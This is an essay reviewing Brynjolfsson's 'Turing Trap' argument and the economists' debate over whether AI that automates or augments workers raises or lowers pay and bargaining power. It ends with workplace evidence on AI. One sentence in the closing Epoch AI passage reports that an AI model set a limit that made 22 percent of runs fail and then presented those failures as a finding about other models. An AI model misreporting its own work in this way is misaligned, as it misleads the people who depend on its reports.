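# Erik Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" and the case for AI that complements people

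## What the 2022 essay argues

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson coined the term "Turing Trap" in *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*. The term refers to an outcome in which machines do the work most people used to be paid for, a small group controls the machines, and everyone else has lost the means to improve their position. Brynjolfsson argues that AI built to imitate people makes this outcome more likely, while AI built to extend what people can do makes it less likely. He thinks the people who build, buy and regulate AI have too many reasons to choose imitation.

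Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University. He has worked on the theme since at least 2011, when he and Andrew McAfee published *Race Against the Machine*, a book about how digital technology affects jobs.

### Human-like, not human-level

The name "Turing Trap" refers to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place.

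To do well in Turing's imitation game, a machine has to hide what it is good at. In one of his sample exchanges, the player pauses for about thirty seconds when asked to add two five-digit numbers, then gives an answer that is off by 100. Turing called it a strong objection that a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does", but he argued that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play well anyway.

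Brynjolfsson admired the Turing test as a teenager but later changed his mind, as he told the economist Anton Korinek in *The Turing Trap*, a public Brookings Institution conversation in November 2022. He now compares a machine that passes the test to a magician's levitation act, which shows that people are gullible but does not overcome gravity.

Brynjolfsson uses the term "human-like" AI rather than "human-level" because "level" implies a single scale, perhaps with people at the top. A 1970s pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, and a chimpanzee has better short-term memory, but both are far worse than people at most other things. A system can therefore greatly surpass people in some respect without resembling them.

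In the essay, automation means using a machine for a task that a person was doing, such as replacing a cashier with a robot. Augmentation means using a machine so that a person can do more, or do something new. Brynjolfsson gave Korinek the example of Cresta, a company whose software suggests what call-centre staff could raise with a caller, while the staff still do the talking.

Economists also classify machines by how they affect demand for workers. A machine is a substitute for a worker if cheaper machines lower demand for that worker, as cheaper pilotless aircraft would for pilots. It is a complement if cheaper machines raise that demand. The jet engine was a complement to pilots because it let them carry far more passengers per hour, and air travel grew so much that airlines needed more pilots than before.

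The jet engine also shows that the distinction between augmentation and automation does not always match the one between complementing and substituting for workers. An engine that lets one pilot do the work of several could just as well have reduced the number of pilots. The outcome depended on passengers, who bought so much more travel when fares fell that total spending on it rose. In a conversation with Korinek, Brynjolfsson listed this response to price as one of six factors that determine whether a technology raises or lowers wages. The others are how far the machine substitutes for people, how far it complements them, how spending changes as people grow richer, how workers respond to wages, and how firms redesign their processes. In the essay, he mostly uses "augmentation" to mean complementing workers and "automation" to mean substituting for them.

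### From replacement to powerlessness

Brynjolfsson argues that an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, because the first adds more to output. He thinks technology has mostly had this effect over the past two centuries, in which median wages have risen more than tenfold. But a machine that does the worker's own task lowers the value of what the worker contributes, and more of the gain goes to the machine's owners and designers. Output still grows, but no economic law ensures that everyone gets a share of it.

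Brynjolfsson grants that a society could let machines do everything and divide the proceeds, but he questions who could enforce the deal, since people whom no producer needs have nothing to withhold. Korinek asked him why not free people from work, since economists' models treat it as a burden. Brynjolfsson answered that many people find meaning in work, and that places where welfare cheques have replaced jobs have some of the highest rates of death from suicide, drugs and alcohol. But he said the key point was that workers can bargain because they can strike or leave for another job, while someone who lives on a universal basic income is "at the mercy" of whoever pays it.

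Brynjolfsson's historical evidence is trade policy. Economists recommended free trade on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but once the winners had gained power, they "reneged on the second part of the bargain". This is only one case, but if anything it understates his worry, because the losers from trade still had votes and could look for other work.

"The Turing Trap" next argues that most of the knowledge an economy needs has always been in people's heads. No one person knows more than a small fraction of what even a medium-sized business needs, so businesses have had to spread decisions, and the influence that comes with them, among many people. An employer also cannot own what an employee knows, but a firm can own, copy and sell the same knowledge once it is stored in a database or a trained model.

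Brynjolfsson supports this with the theory of incomplete contracts. Oliver Hart, with whom he worked as a graduate student, shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his part in it. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) explains, no contract can cover everything that might happen, so it has to settle who decides when something unforeseen comes up and the parties disagree. Whoever holds that right has more bargaining power and gets a better deal once there is something to divide. Owning an asset that the others need also gives a person bargaining power. In an example from Marginal Revolution's blog post *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016), a chef who owns the boat can block the venture, so the others have to give him a share. The theory dealt mostly with physical assets, but it also took account of human ability. Hart and Holmstrom note in *Theory of firm scope*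 (2002) that the standard model assigns ownership to people with "indispensable human capital". Brynjolfsson treats useful knowledge itself as an asset. A person who controls it can command higher pay and a say in decisions, and loses both when somebody else can own it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) modelled this in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. A café chain with a headquarters and two local managers illustrates the model. Each café needs premises and a manager's knowledge of what the neighbourhood likes, and neither is useful without the other. The parties first agree who owns what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning local tastes. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. A manager joins before headquarters in half of those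 orders, so what she could produce alone gets half the weight in her reward.

That half is worth something only if she owns the premises, because then she could run the café without the chain. Headquarters gains no extra incentive from owning premises it lacks the knowledge to use. So as long as the knowledge stays in her head, the café produces most when she owns it.

Now suppose that AI records what she knows, and headquarters can own that too. Let λ be the factor by which running both cafés together multiplies the return to a manager's effort. Let α be the fraction of the return she gets with headquarters' help that she could get alone. Ownership by headquarters then yields more in total whenever

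λ > 1 + 3α.

For a manager who could get half the return alone, a coordination gain of more than two and a half times is enough to shift ownership to headquarters, though a smaller gain can also do so.

This result does not fit easily with the essay's argument. In the model, headquarters takes over because the chain produces more that way, so power could move to the centre even if a government removed every bias in favour of automation. The software that captures the manager's knowledge may also have been helping her. In McKinsey's podcast *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, Brynjolfsson described call centres where AI had brought less skilled staff almost up to the standard of the best. Some of the people running them told him that they no longer had to hire as many of the best. He called this short-sighted, since the knowledge came from those workers. But the software was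 augmentation by his own definition, and it still weakened the position of the people who knew most.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that knowledge will flow only towards the centre. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a chain's know-how, such as in marketing and supply, already sits at headquarters, while local managers follow a manual. AI that spreads this know-how could let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this case, but expect centralisation where local activities depend heavily on one another. Much also depends on whether the restaurant owner can choose among several suppliers of AI, a condition Goldfarb states himself.

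The last step in the argument is that concentrated wealth leads to concentrated political power. Brynjolfsson quotes a remark attributed to the American judge Louis Brandeis, that a country can have democracy or wealth concentrated in a few hands, but not both. The remark is not enough to establish this step, because retired people are a counterexample. Employers do not need them, yet they defend their pensions by voting. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer some mechanisms. Concentrated industries have more capacity to lobby, and American policy already seems to follow the wishes of economic elites more closely than those of average citizens. Firms whose AI systems search and summarise the news can shape what voters hear. People may also invest less in education if it no longer raises their earnings, and less educated populations take less part in civic life. These are reasons to expect that votes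 would protect people less well than they do now, though not that votes would become worthless. If that protection is too weak, people whose work is no longer needed would also be unable to regain a share of the wealth by voting, and would be trapped.

### The claim that augmentation creates more value

Brynjolfsson also argues that replacing people creates less total value than complementing them. He uses the example of Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend who was said to have built statues that moved. If Daedalus had built machines to do every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, they would have herded animals, made pots, woven cloth, repaired carts, and burned incense and chanted for the sick. Labour productivity would have soared and the Greeks would have lived at leisure, but they would still have used clay pots, carts and incense, and been in far worse health than people today. Most of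 the value created since then has come from goods that no ancient king had. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

Brynjolfsson's modern example is bookselling. Jeff Bezos could have put robot cashiers in existing bookshops and cut costs a little. Instead, Amazon changed how people find and buy books by offering a far larger selection, reviews, and ordering from home at any hour.

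The Greek and Amazon stories show persuasively that replacing people with machines one task at a time is wasteful. They make a weaker case for augmentation because they compare old products with new ones rather than automation with augmentation. A fully automated workshop can make new products, and augmentation may only help people make old ones, as a better wheel helps a potter make pots. Machines that could both weave and invent would have taken the Greeks well beyond clay pots. Amazon most clearly extended the abilities of its customers, and the example doesn't show whether bookshop staff ended up with better wages.

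### Why three groups lean towards replacement

Researchers want problems that are new, useful and solvable, and an existing human skill is proof that a solution is possible. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student can pick something that people do and machines do not. Philosophers suggested more targets by listing things that computers would never do, from checkers to poetry. Brynjolfsson thinks that human skills are often both harder and less valuable targets. In 2022 machines still struggled to pick a ripe blueberry or comfort a baby, but they could etch millions of transistors onto a fragment of silicon.

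Managers look at costs, and labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget. A company can cut costs internally, whereas a new product needs buyers. Automating one task at a time also leaves the rest of the business unchanged and makes the gain easy to measure. In the McKinsey podcast, Brynjolfsson recalled a finance chief who planned to get a better measure of the return on AI by counting the jobs each department had cut.

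Brynjolfsson warned managers that automating a whole job was "often brutally difficult". Reading a mammogram, for example, is only one of a radiologist's 27 tasks. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study predates today's language models, and this part of the essay is now the most dated.

Brynjolfsson argues that tax policy favors AI that replaces workers over AI that complements them. He imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit. The first employs a thousand people. It pays corporate and payroll taxes, and its employees pay income and payroll taxes of their own. The second has no employees. It may pay the same corporate tax, but it generates no payroll tax or tax on workers' income, so the government collects far less. The comparison is a little loose. Profit is what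 remains after wages, so the first venture has created more total income, which explains part of the difference in tax.

Brynjolfsson argues that a government gets less of whatever it taxes, and the United States taxes work more heavily than investment gains. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on income from work and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, although the two had been equal in 1986. At the 2021 rates, a person kept $63 of an extra $100 in salary and $80 of an extra $100 in gains. Investors could also put off the tax until they sold the asset, or leave the asset to heirs, who would owe tax only on gains made after they inherited it. These are top personal rates, and the rates a firm faces when it chooses between a worker and a machine have to be measured separately.

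### What Brynjolfsson asks for

Brynjolfsson wants to end the bias towards AI that replaces people rather than complements them. He would tax labour no more heavily than capital, and perhaps less. He would also put public money into training, which firms neglect because trained workers can leave for a competitor, and give researchers benchmarks that reward going beyond what people can do alone. He would let automation continue, especially of dull, dirty or dangerous work, and he told Korinek that he would like AI to advance even faster.

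Brynjolfsson concedes in an endnote that the distinction between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but "can be trickier in practice". In the main text he goes further, saying that most technologies have elements of both and that officials are unlikely to be able to sort them in advance. (The preprint of *The Turing Trap* has the endnote but not this passage.) He therefore prefers broad incentives to mandates or bans. Unlike a mandate, a change in the relative tax on labour does not require anybody to classify each technology, because any firm that finds a way to use AI with more people keeps a little more money. He compares this approach to a carbon tax, which encourages cleaner energy without prescribing the kind.

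Korinek passed on a question from the audience, who wanted to know whether the tractor should never have been invented if automating labour is perilous. Brynjolfsson replied that a tractor still needs a driver, and so created demand for one. Korinek then described a production process with several steps. Automating some steps makes the people who do the rest more valuable, but automating the last step makes them unnecessary. Continued automation would then help workers first and replace them later, and the trap might be unavoidable in the long run. Brynjolfsson agreed that a machine can be a substitute at one level of a system and a complement at another. Critics have since built this difficulty into a formal model.

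Brynjolfsson expected people to stay indispensable for "a few decades", after which societies would need institutions that give people bargaining power even when nobody needs their labour. He did not see this as a challenge for 2022, "or even 2030". Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told him that machines might do most of what people can by 2029, but Brynjolfsson guessed that it would take somewhat longer.

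## Economic theory on whether replacing and complementing can be separated

The main critique of Brynjolfsson's essay is *The Turing Transformation* by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), three economists at the University of Toronto. They argue that a machine that replaces one worker can complement many others, so an engineer's intention to copy a human skill is a poor guide to who will gain. They do not oppose research on AI that helps people, but they would judge a project by its effects on pay and jobs. They use "Turing Transformation" to mean the good outcome, in which automating a scarce skill opens better-paid work to people who lack it.

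### A model in which automation raises most people's pay

The three adapted a model by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shares many of Brynjolfsson's worries. In the model, a firm makes its product by doing two tasks, an expert task that needs a special skill and an ordinary task that doesn't. Output equals the smaller of the two amounts of work, so work on one task beyond the amount done on the other is wasted. A skilled worker can do one unit of either task in an hour, while a generic worker can do one unit of the ordinary task but very little of the expert one.

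Suppose a firm can choose from one skilled and two generic workers, who each have two hours to work and could earn 0.2 an hour elsewhere. The skilled worker, working alone, spends an hour on each of two tasks and makes 1 unit. Splitting the tasks between two people loses 40 percent of the output through poorer coordination, so the skilled worker and a generic worker would together make 1.2 units instead of 2. After paying both what they could earn elsewhere, the firm would keep 0.4, compared with 0.6 if it hired only the skilled worker on the same terms. It therefore hires only the skilled worker, whose pay settles between 0.4 and 1.

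If AI now does the expert task at a cost of 0.4 per unit, every worker can spend both hours on the ordinary task. The 40 percent loss still applies because nobody does both tasks, so each worker's time yields 1.2 units. The AI costs 0.48 of that, and the remaining 0.72 goes to the worker if firms compete for labour.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 0.4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| Each generic worker | 0.4, earned elsewhere | 0.72 |
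| Total pay in the sector | 0.4 to 1 | 2.16 |
| Total pay of all three workers | 1.2 to 1.8 | 2.16 |

Total pay in the sector more than doubles, though part of the rise is money that the generic workers used to earn elsewhere. The skilled worker may lose the skill premium, the extra pay for a scarce skill.

The result depends on the generic workers. Acemoglu's original model had only skilled workers, and in that case using AI would leave 0.72 to share, compared with 1 under the old arrangement. No firm would adopt AI, but the threat of adopting it could still lower the skilled worker's pay. A firm that could hire at the outside wage would keep 0.32 by using AI, so it would refuse to pay more than 0.68 under the old arrangement, and a worker who had been earning 0.9 would have to take a pay cut without any automation.

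With generic workers present, the skilled worker can do better than Agrawal and colleagues suggest. They compare a sector where everyone uses AI with one where nobody does. But the skilled worker still makes 1 unit by doing the whole job, which is more than the 0.72 a worker makes with AI. Total output is highest, at 2.44, when the skilled worker keeps doing the whole job and only the generic workers use AI. If firms compete for the skilled worker too, the premium shrinks but nobody's pay has to fall.

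Which task AI takes over also matters. If AI had learned the ordinary task instead, the generic workers would have stayed outside the sector, and only the skilled worker could have gained.

### Taxis, doctors and translators

London taxi drivers have had to memorise the city's streets since 1865, and most studied for three or four years before passing the test. Phone maps now give anyone the same skill for free. Software does the expert task, finding the route, while people still do the ordinary task, driving. Taxi drivers' wages fell, as Brynjolfsson would expect. But Uber and Lyft combined the maps with digital dispatch and let almost anybody with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. By 2023, more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone, though this comparison counts people, not hours worked.

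Agrawal and colleagues think medicine could follow. Diagnosis is the skill that most sets doctors apart. In 2021 the United States had 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with median pay above $200,000, and 3 million for registered nurses. AI that diagnoses could hold down doctors' pay while nurses, pharmacists and paramedics took on work now closed to them. For translation, they can point to Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu's finding that machine translation raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 percent. Software that threatens translators thus helped people whose skill was selling.

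Agrawal and colleagues say that these examples are selected, and all of them begin with a scarce and mostly well-paid skill. They have some reason to expect that further examples will too. Webb found in 2019 that the most common verbs in machine-learning patents, such as "recognize" and "predict", are also common in descriptions of what relatively well-paid workers do.

Call-centre software shows how hard it can be to distinguish augmentation from automation. Brynjolfsson used software that prompts staff as an example of augmentation, but Agrawal and colleagues class it as automation because working out the answer was the skilled part of the job. They do not dispute his view of its effects, since they rely on a customer-support study that he co-wrote.

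### What the model leaves out

The workers in the model get the whole gain because AI sells at cost. Agrawal and colleagues concede that AI's owners may have enough market power to keep the value. In the example, a sole supplier could raise the price from 0.4 to nearly 0.67, and the generic workers would then earn barely more than the 0.4 they started with. The workers' gain therefore depends on competition among AI suppliers, which Goldfarb hopes for and open models could strengthen.

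The model does not include political power. Brynjolfsson worries about people who no longer have anything to withhold. In the model, firms still need somebody for the ordinary task, so workers could stop production by acting together, though each is easier to replace than the skilled worker was. Gans is also uneasy about power. In his blog post *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he finds more cause for hope than fear in AI itself, partly because he thinks firms adopt it only where it raises productivity a great deal. But he remains "intensely worried" about how political and business institutions make their choices.

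### Augmentation that widened inequality

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that machines built to extend human abilities can leave most workers worse off. Personal computers grew out of the work of Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to augment people, and they handle information in ways that no person can. These computers made educated workers more productive at solving problems and persuading others, while people in bookkeeping, clerical work and manufacturing lost jobs. High-wage and low-wage work grew at the expense of middle-wage work. The internet took over few specific human tasks, but the people and places already at the top gained the most from it.

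The computer is a more doubtful example than the internet of augmentation widening inequality, because economists often describe it as a machine for automating routine office work, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) do in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. On that description, bookkeepers lost out because a machine replaced them, as Brynjolfsson would have predicted. Agrawal and colleagues admit that many people call computers automation, and they decline to insist on either label, since part of their point is that such labels are hard to assign. The example supports that point, but if nobody can say whether computers were augmentation, it cannot show that augmentation widens inequality.

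### Five kinds of technology instead of two

Acemoglu and colleagues think economists can still describe the direction of technology usefully if they use more than two categories. They start from the idea that expertise has to be both necessary and scarce to be worth much. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but the guard earns about $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training.

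They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This standard is stricter than making workers more productive, and only one of their five kinds of technology clearly meets it.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their present tasks better | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
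| Capital-augmenting: present machines work better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood-oxygen meter that a technician can read | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Unclear |
| Task-creating: people do work that did not exist | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up | Up |

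Even a tool that plainly augments workers may not raise their pay, because it can also lower the price of their work. If electricians install cable twice as fast but the price of installation falls by more than half, they earn less per hour. The change described in "The Turing Transformation" looks most like expertise-levelling, which benefits some workers and hurts others.

Three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance show how much designs with the same goal can differ. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics and avionics technicians in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and certification takes training and federal exams. The "Automator" uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to give an untrained person instructions. Airlines would stop paying for expertise they no longer needed, so technicians' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. With the "Assistant", a trained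 technician uploads photographs and readings and gets advice on which tests to run. It lets technicians take on rare faults, but it also lets novices do work that used to need a veteran. "Liftoff" teaches aircraft technicians to service spacecraft. Hardly anybody does that work yet, so the newcomers would have almost no existing workers to undercut.

The tools are good evidence that designers have a choice. They answer Agrawal and colleagues less well, because sorting them requires knowing who else does the work, how scarce those people are and how airlines will respond, none of which an engineer can learn from the software. Tools also change category over time. Once spacecraft technicians are established, a better version of Liftoff will bring them competitors, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge.

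Real products also combine replacing and complementing. The electrical company Schneider Electric has an AI assistant that suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports, and engineers reportedly finish the reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues count it as pro-worker, but they say that nobody has data on its effect on wages and that it could increase competition among technicians.

Both groups of economists agree on most of the facts about taxis. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to everyone else's. They do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker, because it made the old drivers' knowledge less valuable, though they grant that the newcomers gained and now far outnumber the old drivers. Agrawal and colleagues use the same events as their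 main example of success.

This is partly a disagreement about whether expertise or opportunity matters more. But the fall in earnings also fits the Toronto model poorly. In the model, newcomers earn well above the outside wage because firms compete for a fixed pool of three workers and customers buy 3.6 units as readily as they bought 1. But most adults can drive, so the pool of possible drivers is enormous, and each new driver holds down the pay of the rest.

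The case for new tasks rests on history. Machines have been taking over work since the eighteenth century, yet labour's share of American income rose for most of the twentieth. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute this mostly to new kinds of expert work. But that work has often gone to people other than those displaced by machines, so a technology can be pro-worker for labour as a whole without helping the workers it displaces. Weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, long before railways and offices offered better jobs. Since 1980 much of the new work in the United States has been professional, technical or managerial, while machines have displaced mainly factory and clerical workers. Some new work also needs little expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery.

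### The knitting frame

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, by the computer scientist Bernardo Gonçalves (2025), calls the distinction between replacing and complementing workers "conceptually vague, empirically undertested" and a poor fit with economic history. A nineteenth-century knitting frame still needed an operator, who could make far more cloth than a craftsman working by hand. One could say that the frame augmented the operator, but it put several other workers out of a job, whereas with taxis the newcomers who gained outnumbered the incumbents who lost. Gonçalves also doubts Brynjolfsson's example of Amazon. He finds it unclear whether the machines in a warehouse extend the workers or the workers extend the machines, and he asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power.

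Gonçalves also thinks critics have misread Turing. Turing ruled out machines built specially to fool a judge, and wanted human-like mistakes to come from learning. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, never planned to run the test and took it as a definition of the problem. Employers wanted to automate long before Turing proposed the test in 1950, so Gonçalves would blame an economic system that concentrates the gains.

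Brynjolfsson could accept much of this, since he also blames taxes and cost-cutting managers, but it weakens his hope that new benchmarks for researchers would change much. Gonçalves's complaint about testing is fair, but he offers examples rather than a test of his own.

### When AI can do all valuable work

In the Toronto model, AI never learns the ordinary task, so people always have something left to do. Acemoglu and colleagues also rely on a limit to what AI can do. They argue that present AI is better suited to collaboration because a tool has to be nearly flawless to replace an expert, but can make mistakes and still be useful as an adviser. That reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026) collected chapters about what happens if the limits disappear.

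In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers eventually become able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. This includes physical work, through machines that computers control, and even therapy, where enough computing power is supposed to make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist and sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic.

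Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if keeping the amount of it fixed would eventually either stop growth or make its price rise without limit. Producing energy and moving goods are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed. Restrepo proves that computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even though trading partners gain by specialising under the theory of comparative advantage. If people alone did one bottleneck task, the supply of it would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold back the whole economy until compute was used for it too.

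From then on, more compute no longer makes workers more valuable. Where people and computers had multiplied each other's output, their contributions now simply add up. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A(Q + H).

Workers earn the value of the compute their work saves. This wage stays above zero because compute has other uses, but it stops growing with the economy. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where Q is the supply of compute and H is the compute it would take to do people's work in their place. Workers therefore get half of all income when Q equals H, but only 1 percent, at the same wage, when Q has grown to 99 times H. Pay for supplementary work is limited in the same way, because charging more for it than the compute would cost would make it worth automating.

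Total wages are still no lower than they were before such AI existed. Restrepo imagines a few workers moving to a zone without AI and producing as they used to. If they were worth more there than outside, output would rise when they moved, and an efficient market would already have moved them. The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources, because otherwise the zone would have to compete with data centres for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand those supplies, and that wages and rents together would rise anyway, because "we" own the land. But people own very unequal amounts of land, so someone who lives on wages alone could still lose.

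Wages also depend on how automation proceeds. If compute is scarce, automation comes gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and the pace depends on better algorithms, wages change in jumps, and a group's wage drops when AI learns the last task that only that group could do. Korinek described a similar sequence to Brynjolfsson in 2022, in which automation helps workers until it reaches the final step.

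So workers can lose their bargaining power even while wages hold up. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, but that in the world he models they would not be missed. A strike there would reduce output only by what the strikers' work adds, which is a shrinking share of the total. Brynjolfsson warned of this loss of bargaining power. In Restrepo's model it happens regardless of what researchers prefer, because the model takes progress in AI as given.

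Control could move away from workers sooner, while firms still need them. Besides the transfer of local knowledge to headquarters, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model how much a headquarters can attend to. Suppose a chain has N similar cafés and headquarters can coordinate only K of them. As before, λ measures the gain from coordination and α the share of the return that a manager could get alone. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

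λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

If a company has ten cafés whose managers could each get half the return alone, λ has to exceed about 8 when headquarters can handle two cafés, but only about 1.6 when AI lets it handle all ten. The managers' effort is useful in both cases, so being a complement does not protect their say in how the cafés run. Mrs. Fields Cookies did something similar in the 1980s, when it used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples.

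Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see several forces that could keep decisions local. People may stay better at rare cases with little data, although the two expect that advantage to shrink. Distance can have this effect too, since a signal takes minutes to reach Mars, but such delays protect few jobs on Earth, and a local machine could make the decision instead. Laws can also require a human pilot or judge. The abstract of the published chapter is more cautious than the draft. Its wording is that AI "can shift" control, rather than that it does, and it gives more room to choices that favour decentralisation. A legal requirement is one such choice, and it would protect people's role even where a machine did the job better.

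## Evidence from workplaces, payrolls and patents

### AI that prompts support staff

Within a single firm, economists can measure how much of an expert's advantage AI passes on to beginners. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a business software company. The company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Some agents got the tool months before others, so the researchers could compare the two groups while controlling for lasting differences between agents and for changes that affected everyone.

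Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and the least skilled agents gained far more, 34 percent in the 2023 version of the study. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. The likely reason is that the assistant had learned the best agents' methods from past chats, so its suggestions helped other agents but contained little that was new to the best ones.

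The best staff may even be worse off with such tools. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment on customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. AI improved how staff dealt with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers.

The customer-support results can support both the view that such software augments agents and the view that it automates the expert's part of their job. Brynjolfsson can point out that during outages, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had learned something that they kept. But the best agents gained very little, which fits better with the view of Agrawal and colleagues, who call the software automation. Data on pay would help settle the dispute, because Agrawal and colleagues' model of the Turing Transformation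 predicts a smaller skill premium, but the study measured agents' output, not what their skill could earn elsewhere.

The study also does not establish what happens to the number of jobs. If customers bring the same number of problems as before, a company whose agents resolve 15 percent more problems an hour needs 13 percent fewer agents, but if better service brings in more customers, the company may need as many agents as before.

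*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, all of them in the last two years. In middle-income countries, half of the call-centre workers who move to other work end up in customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher.

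In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared and then fell behind it, so AI is a plausible cause. But this evidence rests on timing, and countries' experiences differ. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. Jamaica's outsourcing sector lost a third of its jobs in two years, but the head of its trade association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of suitable workers, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). AI can also move jobs between countries. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software helps people work across languages.

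Even proof that AI caused the fall would not show whether the AI replaced workers or assisted them. A chatbot that answers customers by itself reduces the need for human agents, and so does an assistant that lets each agent answer more customers.

### People with AI against AI alone

Brynjolfsson's hope for augmentation depends on people continuing to add something to what machines can do. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone collected the early evidence in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding AI helped where people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse where the AI was better, presumably because people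 could not tell when to overrule it. Teams lost most when they had to make a decision and did better when they had to create something.

Most of those experiments used systems much weaker than today's, but stronger AI does not necessarily make human-AI teams better. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some people could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out necessary details, or failed to pick the right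 answer from the model's suggestions.

The AI did worse with these people than it did alone. But they were not doctors, and when the AI worked alone, a doctor had already picked out the relevant facts and written them down. A real patient has to do that first. The trial is therefore better evidence that people and AI communicate badly than that people have nothing to contribute. A developer could respond by making the software ask better questions, which would be augmentation, or by leaving the person out.

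Tests of AI on whole pieces of work suggest that people still contribute a lot in professional jobs. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models met 65 percent of the criteria on average in October 2026. They call this a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised any work of that standard from a person. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

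Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still fell short in November, when none of the six tested met the standard for employees on any task. However, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from the test because AI could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

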